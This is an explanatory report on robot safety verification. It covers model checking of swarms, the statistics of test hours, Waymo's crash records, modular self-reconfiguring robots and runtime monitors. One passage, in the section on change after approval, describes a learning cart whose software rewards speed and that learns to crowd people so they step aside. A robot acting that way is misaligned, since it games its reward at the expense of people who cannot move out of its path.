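PRISM explores every path through its model, but the team built that model from averaged simulation data. Suppose four robots block the exit throughout one run out of 1,000. At any given second, they add as much to the average as one robot in the zone in each of four runs. PRISM therefore can't distinguish a rare blockage from a few harmless visits.

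The team also simplified the data to keep the model small. It divided the probability of each activity into five bands of equal width. If the bands cover the whole range from 0 to 1, probabilities of 1% and 19% fall in the same band. The team sampled the simple simulation once per simulated second. A robot at top speed can travel 2 metres in that time, which is far enough to cut through a corner of the red zone between samples.

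One result of the model built from the detailed simulation seems to repeat the simulation's own data. In the model, a robot is in the red zone in 46 of 200 timesteps, and the study reports an average of 46 seconds in the zone for the simulation. A counterexample from such a model is useful, but a proof that no robot ever enters the zone would apply only to the averaged record of the simulated runs.

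In *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015) propose a different approach, in which engineers use many simulated runs to estimate how likely a group behaviour is. The method is not meant to cover every case. For the cloakroom, engineers could keep the thousand runs separate and report how many included a long blockage.

### What the tests found

The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulations and in the physical trials. In the model built from the simple simulation, PRISM found a counterexample in which a robot enters the red zone at timestep 11, probably about 11 seconds into the run.

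| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds | 1.6 |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.6 |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds | 4.0 |

This fault was easy to find. The robots had no instruction to keep away from the exit, and the tape that marked the zones in the laboratory had no effect on them. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly over the whole arena, the probability that at least one was in the zone at a given moment would be

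1 − (1 − 0.115)⁵ ≈ 0.46

That is about 91 seconds in a run of 200. The real robots started on the far side of the arena, so 73 seconds is roughly as expected. A careful reader of the design could have predicted the violation without tests. The study therefore shows that the methods can detect a fault that is present for a quarter to a third of the time, but gives little indication of how well they would detect one that occurs once a month.

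The differences between simulation and reality are more informative. In all three rows of the table, the real robots did worse than the simulated ones, and the gap was widest for the time that two or more robots spent in the amber zone. If a certifier had allowed at most 20 seconds of this per run, the swarm would have passed in the detailed simulation, with 11 seconds, and failed in the laboratory, with 44.

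Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some difference between the simulated and real results, because the robots move at random and small inaccuracies in a simulation accumulate over a run. They consider it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out whether the difference would shrink with more data. With five real runs and ten simulated ones, some of the difference could be due to chance.

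Gaps in the position data add to the uncertainty. The cameras could lose sight of a robot, for instance when it was under a carrier. Position data covered between 79% and 90% of the recording time, and the longest gap for a single robot was 22.8 seconds. The team filled in each second with the nearest available reading, so a robot that disappeared near the exit could have been counted as inside the zone for several seconds too many or too few.

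The evidence on stationary robots is thinner because the team checked this requirement against data from the simple simulation, and the physical trials produced evidence only on the fire exit.

### The case for combining methods

The idea of corroboration comes from research on a robot that hands objects to a person. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) combines formal methods, simulation and experiments with a real robot, and claims that together they give more certainty than any one alone. Each method makes up for a weakness in another. For example, experiments test the real robot but cover very few of its behaviours, whereas a model checker can cover every behaviour of a simplified version.

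Abeywickrama and colleagues also argue that because changing a design costs money, a developer can more easily justify a change if several methods find the same fault. Using several methods also helped the team find other problems. PRISM showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, which could leave them permanently busy without getting anything done. The verification engineers noticed that the simple simulation had no separate step for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

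This seems a good case for using several methods during development, since developers can use the simulations and the model to find such a fault earlier and more cheaply, and to help explain it. The physical trials alone would have been enough to show that the fault exists, though, because a single real robot in the red zone breaks the rule.

### If every method had found nothing

If the methods agreed that there was no fault, that would be much weaker evidence, because they share assumptions. The team built the PRISM model from the simulations, and modelled the simulations on the laboratory. All three have the same floor plan, five robots, three carriers and no guests. None of the tests will show whether the robots would crowd towards the exit to get round a child sitting in the delivery area.

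Suppose there are three methods and each has a 20% chance of missing a given fault. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, or one in 125. Now suppose that one fault in ten depends on something all three leave out, such as guests. The probability that they all miss a fault is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

That is about one in nine. A fourth method with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an assessor should ask what the methods have in common before counting how many agree.

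Shared assumptions can also produce false alarms, as when the model of Dixon and colleagues separated two robots that would probably have stayed together in reality. False alarms are easier to deal with than missed faults, because they give engineers a counterexample to test on real robots.

Varying the tests would therefore help more than running more of them in the same arena. AERoS calls for some of this variety, including faulty robots, sloping floors and several environments. Abeywickrama and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the cloakroom study in May 2025, and its evidence still comes from a single laboratory layout.

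Research on flying swarms has begun to move outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights across six swarm deployments, made to test a method that lets drones verify among themselves that they will not collide. Of the 330 recent conference papers it surveys on controlling, verifying or managing swarms, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and only 1% flew more than three aircraft outdoors. Many of the indoor tests rely on precise camera systems to give the robots their positions. The Bristol team used its cameras only to record positions, so its robots had no such help, though they were tested without a crowd, bad weather or busy radio channels.

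For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the fire exit, programming the robots to stay away from it, and repeating all the tests. This remedy is sensible, and the repeated tests would test the methods harder because violations should become rare. The beacon would also become part of a safety function, so the safety case would have to cover what the robots do if a fire cuts the beacon's power.

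## How much testing would be enough

Suppose the hospital cart stops in time in all 30 of its test runs. It could still have a fault that makes it stop too late once in every 50 runs on average, because a cart with that fault has a better than even chance of passing all 30. To interpret the result, an assessor has to work out how often the cart could fail in use and still pass every test.

### What a clean record rules out

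If a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Assessors often look for the value of p that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a robot completes its tests without a failure, statisticians can claim 95% confidence that its true failure probability is below a calculated limit. This means that a robot with a failure probability above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. The probability that this particular robot is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the robot seemed before the tests.

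| Trials without a failure | Failure probability could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The cloakroom team ran its real robots five times, and even five clean runs could not have ruled out a failure probability as high as 45%. The Siemens team interrupted communication with its humanoid twelve times, and the robot never fell.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is close to 3/n, provided n is at least about 30. A similar approximation applies to operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Performance level e requires a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so demonstrating it by testing takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, or 3,400 years for one robot running continuously. If one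 failure occurs, the test time needed rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

Testing works well for modest claims. One of the cloakroom requirements is fewer than one high-speed collision a day, and three days of testing without such a collision would support it at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of fewer than one blocked fire exit in ten years would take 30 years of testing without a blocked exit.

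### Robot-hours and swarm-hours

A manufacturer can shorten the wait by testing many robots at once. A thousand carts running continuously, each in a different hospital, would accumulate 3 × 10⁷ robot-hours in about 3.4 years. This is expensive but possible, and a successful product might accumulate that many hours in ordinary service.

Testing a thousand robots at once doesn't shorten the test if they form a single swarm and the hazard comes from the swarm as a whole, such as blocking an exit. A thousand robots working together for an hour provide only one swarm-hour of testing, so the manufacturer would still need about 3,400 years. Finishing in 3.4 years would take a thousand such swarms, or a million robots in total.

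The manufacturer could split its robots into 200 groups of five and finish testing in about 17 years, but the evidence would apply only to groups of five, because a swarm's behaviour can change with its size.

Some swarm hazards are easier to test. If the hazard is brake failure in a single robot, each robot's hours count separately, even inside a swarm. If a large building contains several groups that never meet, their hours also add up, provided someone can show that the groups don't affect each other. The assessor therefore has to decide, for each hazard, what counts as one trial.

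### Why testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers met this problem with flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. They add that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

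They also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Developers test a program, fix each bug they find, record how quickly failures become rarer, and extrapolate the trend to predict the latest version's reliability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

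Another idea is to have separate teams write their own versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on, in the hope that the teams won't all make the same mistake. The calculated failure rate of the combined system is valid only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm this independence at such low failure rates, because that would require observing how often the versions fail together.

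*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. It also points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

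The same arithmetic applies to driving. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes a perfect record, which is the easiest case. Suppose instead that the cars have fatal crashes at a rate 20% lower than human drivers. It would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. If the cars were only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that their cars are safe through test driving alone.

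### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas assume that the trials are independent, that the test conditions represent the robot's real work, and that the system stays the same throughout. Each of these assumptions is easy to violate without noticing.

Thirty braking runs of a cart on one morning, with the same tyres, floor and battery, are closer to one trial repeated 30 times than to 30 independent trials. They show that the cart brakes reliably under those conditions, but give little evidence about how it would brake on worn tyres. Tests on several robots that run the same software aren't fully independent either.

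Test conditions are hard to keep representative because a robot's work changes after release. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes an example from San Francisco. During early testing, one company's cars drove mostly in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved to busier areas, where the expected crash rate for human drivers was more than 30% above that average. A prediction based on the early miles would have been too optimistic.

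No system will stay the same for 3,400 years, and even within 3.4 years the manufacturer will probably update the software, which strictly speaking restarts the count.

When these assumptions fail, the testing needed is usually longer than the formula gives, so 3 × 10⁷ hours is best treated as a minimum for anyone who relies on testing alone.

### Getting by with fewer hours

Developers have several ways to reduce the number of hours, and each replaces test time with an assumption that somebody has to defend.

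Testers can measure an event that is more common than the harm they care about. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags would still protect people in driverless cars. By Bishop's estimate, about a million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers. The table in *Driving to Safety* gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, still far less than the 275 million for deaths. This approach assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's.

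They can also use what they knew before the test. Bayesian statistics combines an earlier belief, called a prior, with new evidence. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most engineers can justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement, such as "our design work and verification make us 90% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour." The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

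Let θ be the team's confidence, before testing, that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the limit it has to meet. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly ε if the team is right, and only just above b if it is wrong, where testing is least likely to expose the error. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least

θ·e^(−εT) / [θ·e^(−εT) + (1 − θ)·e^(−bT)]

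With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁸ and b = 10⁻⁷, confidence reaches 95% after about 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million. A thousand separate robots could finish in about 11 months, but a single swarm would still need about 950 years. If the team starts with 50% confidence, it needs about 33 million hours, slightly more than with no prior. If it starts with 95%, it needs no test hours. The method makes good use of earlier evidence, but most of the effort goes into justifying θ, and a team that wants to finish early has a reason to overstate it.

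Accelerated testing fits more trials into each hour. Butler and Finelli show that it can work for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to cut. The same is true of a robot that is constantly balancing or steering. Testers also have to decide whether each response was correct, which can take longer than the response.

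Robots spend a lot of time in undemanding situations, which scenario-based testing skips. Suppose a person steps into the cart's path about once every 100 hours. If testers stage this 3,000 times without a failure, the probability of failure per encounter is below 0.1%, and the rate of failures from this cause is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. At two minutes a run, the tests take 100 hours and replace 300,000 hours of operation in the corridor. But this estimate is valid only if the testers know how often the encounter happens and the staged encounters resemble real ones. The tests also provide no evidence about scenarios nobody thought to stage, such as a patient leaning on the parked cart.

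Simulation is faster still, but a simulator can only reveal failures it can reproduce. If the cart completes a million simulated hours and 1,000 real ones without a failure, the rate of failures the simulator can reproduce is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, provided it reproduces them as often as they really happen. For other failures, only the real hours count, and the limit is 3 × 10⁻³ per hour. The first limit can also be too low, since the cloakroom robots spent much more time near the fire exit in reality than in the detailed simulation. A developer who wants credit for simulated hours has to compare the simulator with real robots, which takes more real hours.

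### What robotaxis have shown in service

The remaining option is to release a robot in stages and learn from its record, and robotaxis are the strongest example. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. No other civilian robot that moves among the public has a comparable published record.

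Several studies compare these cars with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, one covering 7.1 million miles and the other 56.7 million. The second is a peer-reviewed study from 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports its main results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison based on insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, published a study in July 2026, which ConsumerAffairs summarises in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

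| Comparison | Driverless miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 68% in crashes a person would report to police, 81% in injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% in suspected serious injuries |
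| Waymo's website, data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

These are overlapping parts of the same record, so they aren't five independent confirmations. They do show that the result holds under different definitions of a crash and different ways of estimating what human drivers would have done.

Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals as error bars on its charts, and they can be roughly checked against the published counts. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 182, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the company reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about three instead of 58. With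 only three events, the range is wider, from about 85% to 99%, but the reduction is still far too large to be due to chance.

These ranges don't account for uncertainty in the human figure. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The reduction in injury crashes is 82% with that correction and would still be about 74% without it.

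The figures for single cities need more caution. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven in Atlanta, and that its cars had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance, e^(−1.2), of also having none. By June the expected number had risen to about 1.9, and the chance was still 15%. Waymo's website gives the reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta as 100%. A record of zero crashes is convincing at the 95% level only once human drivers would be expected to have had about three over the same miles, which is the rule of 3/n in another form.

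### Objections to the comparison

Critics argue that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that such comparisons mainly show the effect of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In the insurance study, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims when compared with only the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance. That comparison still includes distracted drivers.

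The IIHS study is useful because Waymo didn't conduct it, although Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. The researchers had to judge which of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and settled on 22%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

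For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Still, each figure alone would give readers a very different impression.

The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report, but this method can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do. The safety evidence for robotaxis therefore applies only to Waymo.

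Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that combined safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The swarm arithmetic strengthens his objection. When Waymo's cars added to the gridlock in San Francisco in December 2025, the problem involved the whole fleet. Crashes per mile don't measure this kind of failure, and millions of car-miles are little help in estimating how often it will recur. A fleet gains only one year of relevant experience per year, however many cars it has.

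### Fatal crashes, and what was knowable before release

Waymo's record shows much less about deaths than about injuries. The company combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

Scanlon and colleagues put the American death rate for 2024 at 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.3 deaths. A fleet that drove that distance with no deaths would only just pass the test, which requires 250 million miles in that case. A fleet with one death would need about 395 million. Even a pass would be hard to interpret, because the national average includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

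If the cars halve the death rate, demonstrating it would take roughly a billion miles by the formula Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total in just under four years. This is far shorter than the 500 years in the original example because the fleet is much larger and the assumed improvement is greater.

In the meantime, Bishop's suggestion looks fairly good. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% for human drivers, so its crashes have been milder as well as rarer. Its death rate is therefore probably lower too, although this inference rests on only three serious crashes. Nobody could have known Waymo's percentage before its cars were in service.

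The developers could not have learned much about serious injuries from ordinary road tests either. By 2015, Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. At the human rate Waymo now uses, people driving that distance would have about 0.3 serious-injury crashes, so a record without any would have been almost no evidence of safety. Trained drivers also sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and developers had to reconstruct what the car would have done without them. Showing that the cars match the human rate takes about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash and with nobody at the wheel. On public streets, such a test exposes pedestrians to much the same risk as a release.

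Under staged release, the public bears part of the risk while the evidence is still limited, and pedestrians haven't agreed to take part. Kalra and Paddock expected pilot studies to be essential, and proposed that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability for them.

Even after a first stage of T hours without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3/T, which would mean three failures on average in the next T hours. A hospital that has run one cart for a year without a failure and then buys ten will accumulate another year's worth of operating hours in about five weeks. It would be sensible to add the carts a few at a time, starting on a ward where a failure would do the least harm.

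## When the robot changes after approval

A hospital that adds carts a few at a time assumes that next year's carts will behave like the one it has already watched. A software update, a new camera or a larger fleet can change that behavior. The product name usually stays the same through such changes, so the hospital can't use it to determine whether a new cart will behave like the old one.

Assessors can check a changed cart one safety claim at a time, treating it as the same system for each claim whose evidence still applies. New tyres invalidate only the braking trials, and a new camera only the detection trials. However, this check misses hazards that no existing claim covers. A cart with a new handrail may brake and detect people exactly as before, but patients will be more likely to lean on it.

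### Four kinds of change

A software update is the easiest kind of change to assess, because people decide when to release it and can test the new version first. They can also go back to the old version. When robots work in a group, the changeover needs its own assessment. If a hospital updates ten carts one at a time, it runs nine different mixtures of old and new carts before the update is complete, and the maker may have tested none of them.

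A robot that learns in service changes its behaviour as it works rather than through a scheduled release, so nobody tests the new behaviour before people encounter it. For example, a delivery cart whose software rewards speed may learn to drive close to people because they step aside. This may cause no accidents until the cart approaches someone who can't move out of the way.

Learning also makes it harder to pool test hours across robots. A maker can add up the hours of a thousand identical carts, but if each cart learns from its own ward, they gradually become a thousand different systems, each with a short record. The maker can avoid this by collecting the data, training one new version centrally and testing it before release. Learning then becomes a software update, and the maker can argue that its safety components aren't "self-evolving" under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

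A swarm changes when robots leave to charge, break down or arrive from another floor, even if no individual robot is modified. Dixon and colleagues checked a model in which a property held for two robots but failed when a third was added. Approval for a swarm therefore has to state which group sizes it covers, and the evidence has to cover those sizes.

The fourth kind of change is to the robot's body.

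### Robots that rearrange themselves

*Multi-Robot Organisms* (2011) describes the robots developed in Symbrion and Replicator, two research projects funded by the European Commission. The robots can work as a swarm of independent units or join together into larger "organisms". A system like this can change its membership and then its shape within one task. Replicator's full title also included the word "self-programming", which would mean that the software could change too.

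*Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) describes robots made of units that grip each other to connect. A single unit, called the brain unit, controls the combined body. Each unit stores a description of itself and of the units attached below it. When two robots merge, one brain unit gives up control, and a message describing the new part of the body travels up to the other. Until the message arrives, the remaining brain unit has an out-of-date description of the robot's body.

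The same method lets a robot repair itself. Mathews and colleagues built a Y-shaped robot from eight units and simulated a fault in its brain unit. The three units attached to the brain unit detached when they detected that its regular signal had stopped. This left three separate robots, each with its own brain unit, which then merged into a new robot of roughly the original shape. An assessor would have to decide whether the original approval covered the three intermediate robots. Partial failure is also a problem, because a brain unit that makes bad decisions but keeps sending its signal would stay in control.

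*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes faster robots built from modules that each have a motor, battery, computer and sensors. A person bolts the modules together, so the robots can't yet rearrange themselves, but damage can change their shape. The researchers trained a controller to cope with missing parts, and a four-legged robot could still move after they separated modules from it. A single module can also roll and jump by itself, so an accident after approval could leave two working robots, neither of which has been assessed.

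Researchers are still developing robots that rearrange themselves. *RhoMorph* (2026) presents rhombus-shaped modules that deform as they reconfigure, and *Reconfiguration-Complete Motion Primitives with Constructive Planning for Deformable Planar Modular Robots* (2026) covers motion planning for flat robots made from deformable modules.

### How many shapes there are, and what changes with them

A robot made of identical square modules joined edge to edge can take many more flat shapes as modules are added. If rotations and mirror images count as the same shape, three modules can form two shapes, four can form five, ten can form 4,655, and twenty can form more than 2.8 billion. A laboratory testing one shape a minute without stopping would need a little over three days for the ten-module robot and about 5,500 years for the twenty-module robot.

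Real modules often connect in more ways than squares do. Yu and colleagues count 435 ways to join two of their modules. They estimate the number of different robots with N modules as 864^(N−1)/N, which gives about 110 billion for five modules. They built and tested four designs with three or more modules.

Several safety properties depend on a modular robot's shape. Adding modules usually extends its reach, so people have to stand further away. It also adds mass. One of the modular legs weighs about 1.4 kilograms and five weigh about 6.8, so a five-module robot hits someone with five times the energy of a single module moving at the same speed. A new module may also block a sensor's view, although the merged robots of Mathews and colleagues gain the sensors of every unit that joins.

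Rearranging a robot's modules can change its stability even when their number stays the same. A column of n identical cubes starts to tip when it brakes harder than g/n, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For ten cubes the limit is 0.98 metres per second squared, slightly less than the hospital cart's braking of 1 metre per second squared on a dry floor. The same ten cubes laid flat in a row, in the direction of travel, would tip only above about 98 metres per second squared, and ordinary wheels would skid at a much lower deceleration.

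Stopping distance depends on shape because a warning has to travel through the body. In the robots of Mathews and colleagues, the worst-case reaction time is

t = 2·L·τ

L is the number of units on the path from the brain unit to the most distant unit, and τ is the delay between neighbours, 0.1 seconds. The factor of 2 accounts for the warning travelling to the brain unit and the command travelling back. If the delay is significant, units near the brain unit also wait before acting, so that the whole body moves together.

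Suppose the hospital's carts could join up in this way. At 0.8 metres per second on a wet floor, with brakes as good as before, they would need these distances:

| Robot | Worst-case reaction time (seconds) | Stopping distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Single cart, as assessed | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Four units | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| Six units | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| Ten units | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Ten units in a straight line | 2.0 | 2.24 |

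The reaction times for four, six and ten units come from robots the team built. The last row uses the team's upper limit for a line. The ward's limit is one metre, so the four-unit robot passes and the six-unit robot fails.

The formula also lets an assessor approve a general rule instead of testing the shapes one by one. Every shape with L of at most 2 meets the one-metre limit, however the units are arranged, provided the braking is unaffected. This works only for properties with a simple formula, and there is none for whether a learned way of walking will work on wet grass.

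### Three answers

Some engineers would forbid such changes or freeze the robot at approval. Burton and McDermid, for example, think systems that adapt their own goals should not be considered for safety-related tasks in open and changing surroundings, because having to show that the new goals are appropriate too adds another layer of uncertainty. Freezing the robot keeps the test evidence relevant for longer, but it also keeps known faults in service until somebody approves a correction, and it removes most of the reason to buy a robot that can change shape. A frozen robot's tyres still wear out, and the ward it works in can still change its routine.

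Others would approve an envelope, a set of limits within which the robot may change freely. The cart could learn new routes as long as it never exceeded 0.8 metres per second. Supporters argue that an assessor can check a few limits far more thoroughly than a complicated controller. The hard part is choosing limits that keep people safe and still let the robot do its job.

The third answer is to keep assessing the robot in service. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that assessment before release forces developers to assume the worst case everywhere, which would make autonomous systems too expensive to develop. If a cart can measure how slippery the floor is, it doesn't have to drive at its wet-floor speed all day. But the measurement then becomes part of the safety argument, so someone has to show that the cart can tell a wet floor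 from a dry one.

In practice the second and third answers overlap, because a robot has to keep checking whether it is inside its envelope.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

A runtime monitor watches a robot in service and intervenes when it nears a stated limit. Engineers often combine it with two controllers. One is complicated, does the useful work and may change over time. The other can do only something simple, such as brake, and engineers verify it as thoroughly as they can. For the hospital cart, the monitor could work like this:

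1. It measures the cart's speed and the free distance ahead.
2. It calculates how far the cart would travel if the complicated controller kept driving until the next check and the simple one then had to stop it.
3. If that distance fits into the free space with some margin, the monitor lets the complicated controller's command through.
4. If not, the simple controller brakes.
5. When the way is clear again, the complicated controller gets control back.

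If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second needs 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.64 = 0.88 metres on a wet floor, plus the margin. This calculation doesn't depend on how the complicated controller chose its command, so it still holds if the maker replaces that controller or lets it learn.

A change of shape is different because it alters the numbers in the calculation. Control engineers use "safety certificate" to mean a mathematical function that identifies the states from which a robot can stay safe, not a certificate from a test body. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that most methods construct these functions in advance because the computation can be demanding. That suits a robot with one body or a few approved shapes. A robot with billions of shapes would need either a rule that covers many of them or some computation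 during operation.

In the method of *Planning to Stop* (2026), the emergency brake fallback guarantees only that the robot can abort safely. To arrive successfully, the robot must also complete the planned stop at its goal. The fallback's guarantee applies to a real robot only if the controller does what the certified plan assumes.

### Robots that check their own approval

In 2018, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that the monitor should check the assumptions behind a robot's approval as well as single limits. They call this self-certification. The robot checks whether it is still within the bounds of its existing certificate and acts if it is not. The name is slightly misleading, because the robot doesn't grant itself a new certificate.

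The design includes four descriptions, called models, that the robot's software can consult. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the certification process, including the safety case. The self model describes the robot's parts and how each should behave. The task model lists the jobs to be done, and the interaction model sets out what the robot must tell people. Runtime monitors compare events with the safety model, and a decision-making program, called the agent, chooses the response.

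The worked example is an uncrewed aircraft that must report its status to a ground station at least once a second:

1. The aircraft's health monitoring detects damage to the antenna and updates the self model.
2. The self model states that the antenna works if, and only if, it can both send and receive.
3. A monitor concludes that the aircraft can't send, so it can't meet the reporting rule, and alerts the agent.
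4. The agent checks how bad the failure is. If only receiving has failed, the aircraft can still report and may continue.
5. Otherwise the agent looks for another way to communicate. In the worst case, it makes an emergency landing.

The statement in the self model shows only that sending or receiving has failed, so the alarm in the third step may be false. A false alarm errs on the safe side, and the fourth step corrects it. Missed faults are more worrying. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. The agent can easily detect a drop to 10, but wrong values reported at the right rate are often harder to detect.

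They describe an architecture that they had not yet built and tested. They expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents from which software can't easily extract rules. The monitors will also miss any hazard that the safety case omits. For example, if the safety case for a self-certifying hospital cart covers speed and braking but not patients leaning on the cart, the cart would check its speed and brakes but could still drive away while a patient was leaning on it.

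### Certificates with conditions attached

Self-certification concerns one robot, but systems from different makers may be connected during use. A farmer might connect one company's baler to another company's tractor so that the baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. Each maker has assessed its own machine, and testing every possible pair would cost too much. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that combining safe systems does not automatically produce a safe whole. It reports that one remedy, the conditional safety certificate, has been researched and applied for more than ten years.

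A conditional certificate is a list of guarantees that software can read, each with the conditions under which it holds. Some conditions concern the other machine, and some are checks that the machines carry out on the spot. The baler's certificate might contain three:

- Full automatic driving, if the tractor guarantees, at a high level of integrity, that it won't start moving unprompted.
- Full automatic driving in remote fields only, if the tractor guarantees this at a lower level and a position check confirms the location.
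- No automatic steering or starting, with no conditions.

When the farmer connects the machines, those that depend on nothing else report their guarantees first. The baler then selects its best guarantee for which all conditions hold. Experts have already reviewed the reasoning behind each guarantee, so the machines only need to check which conditions hold.

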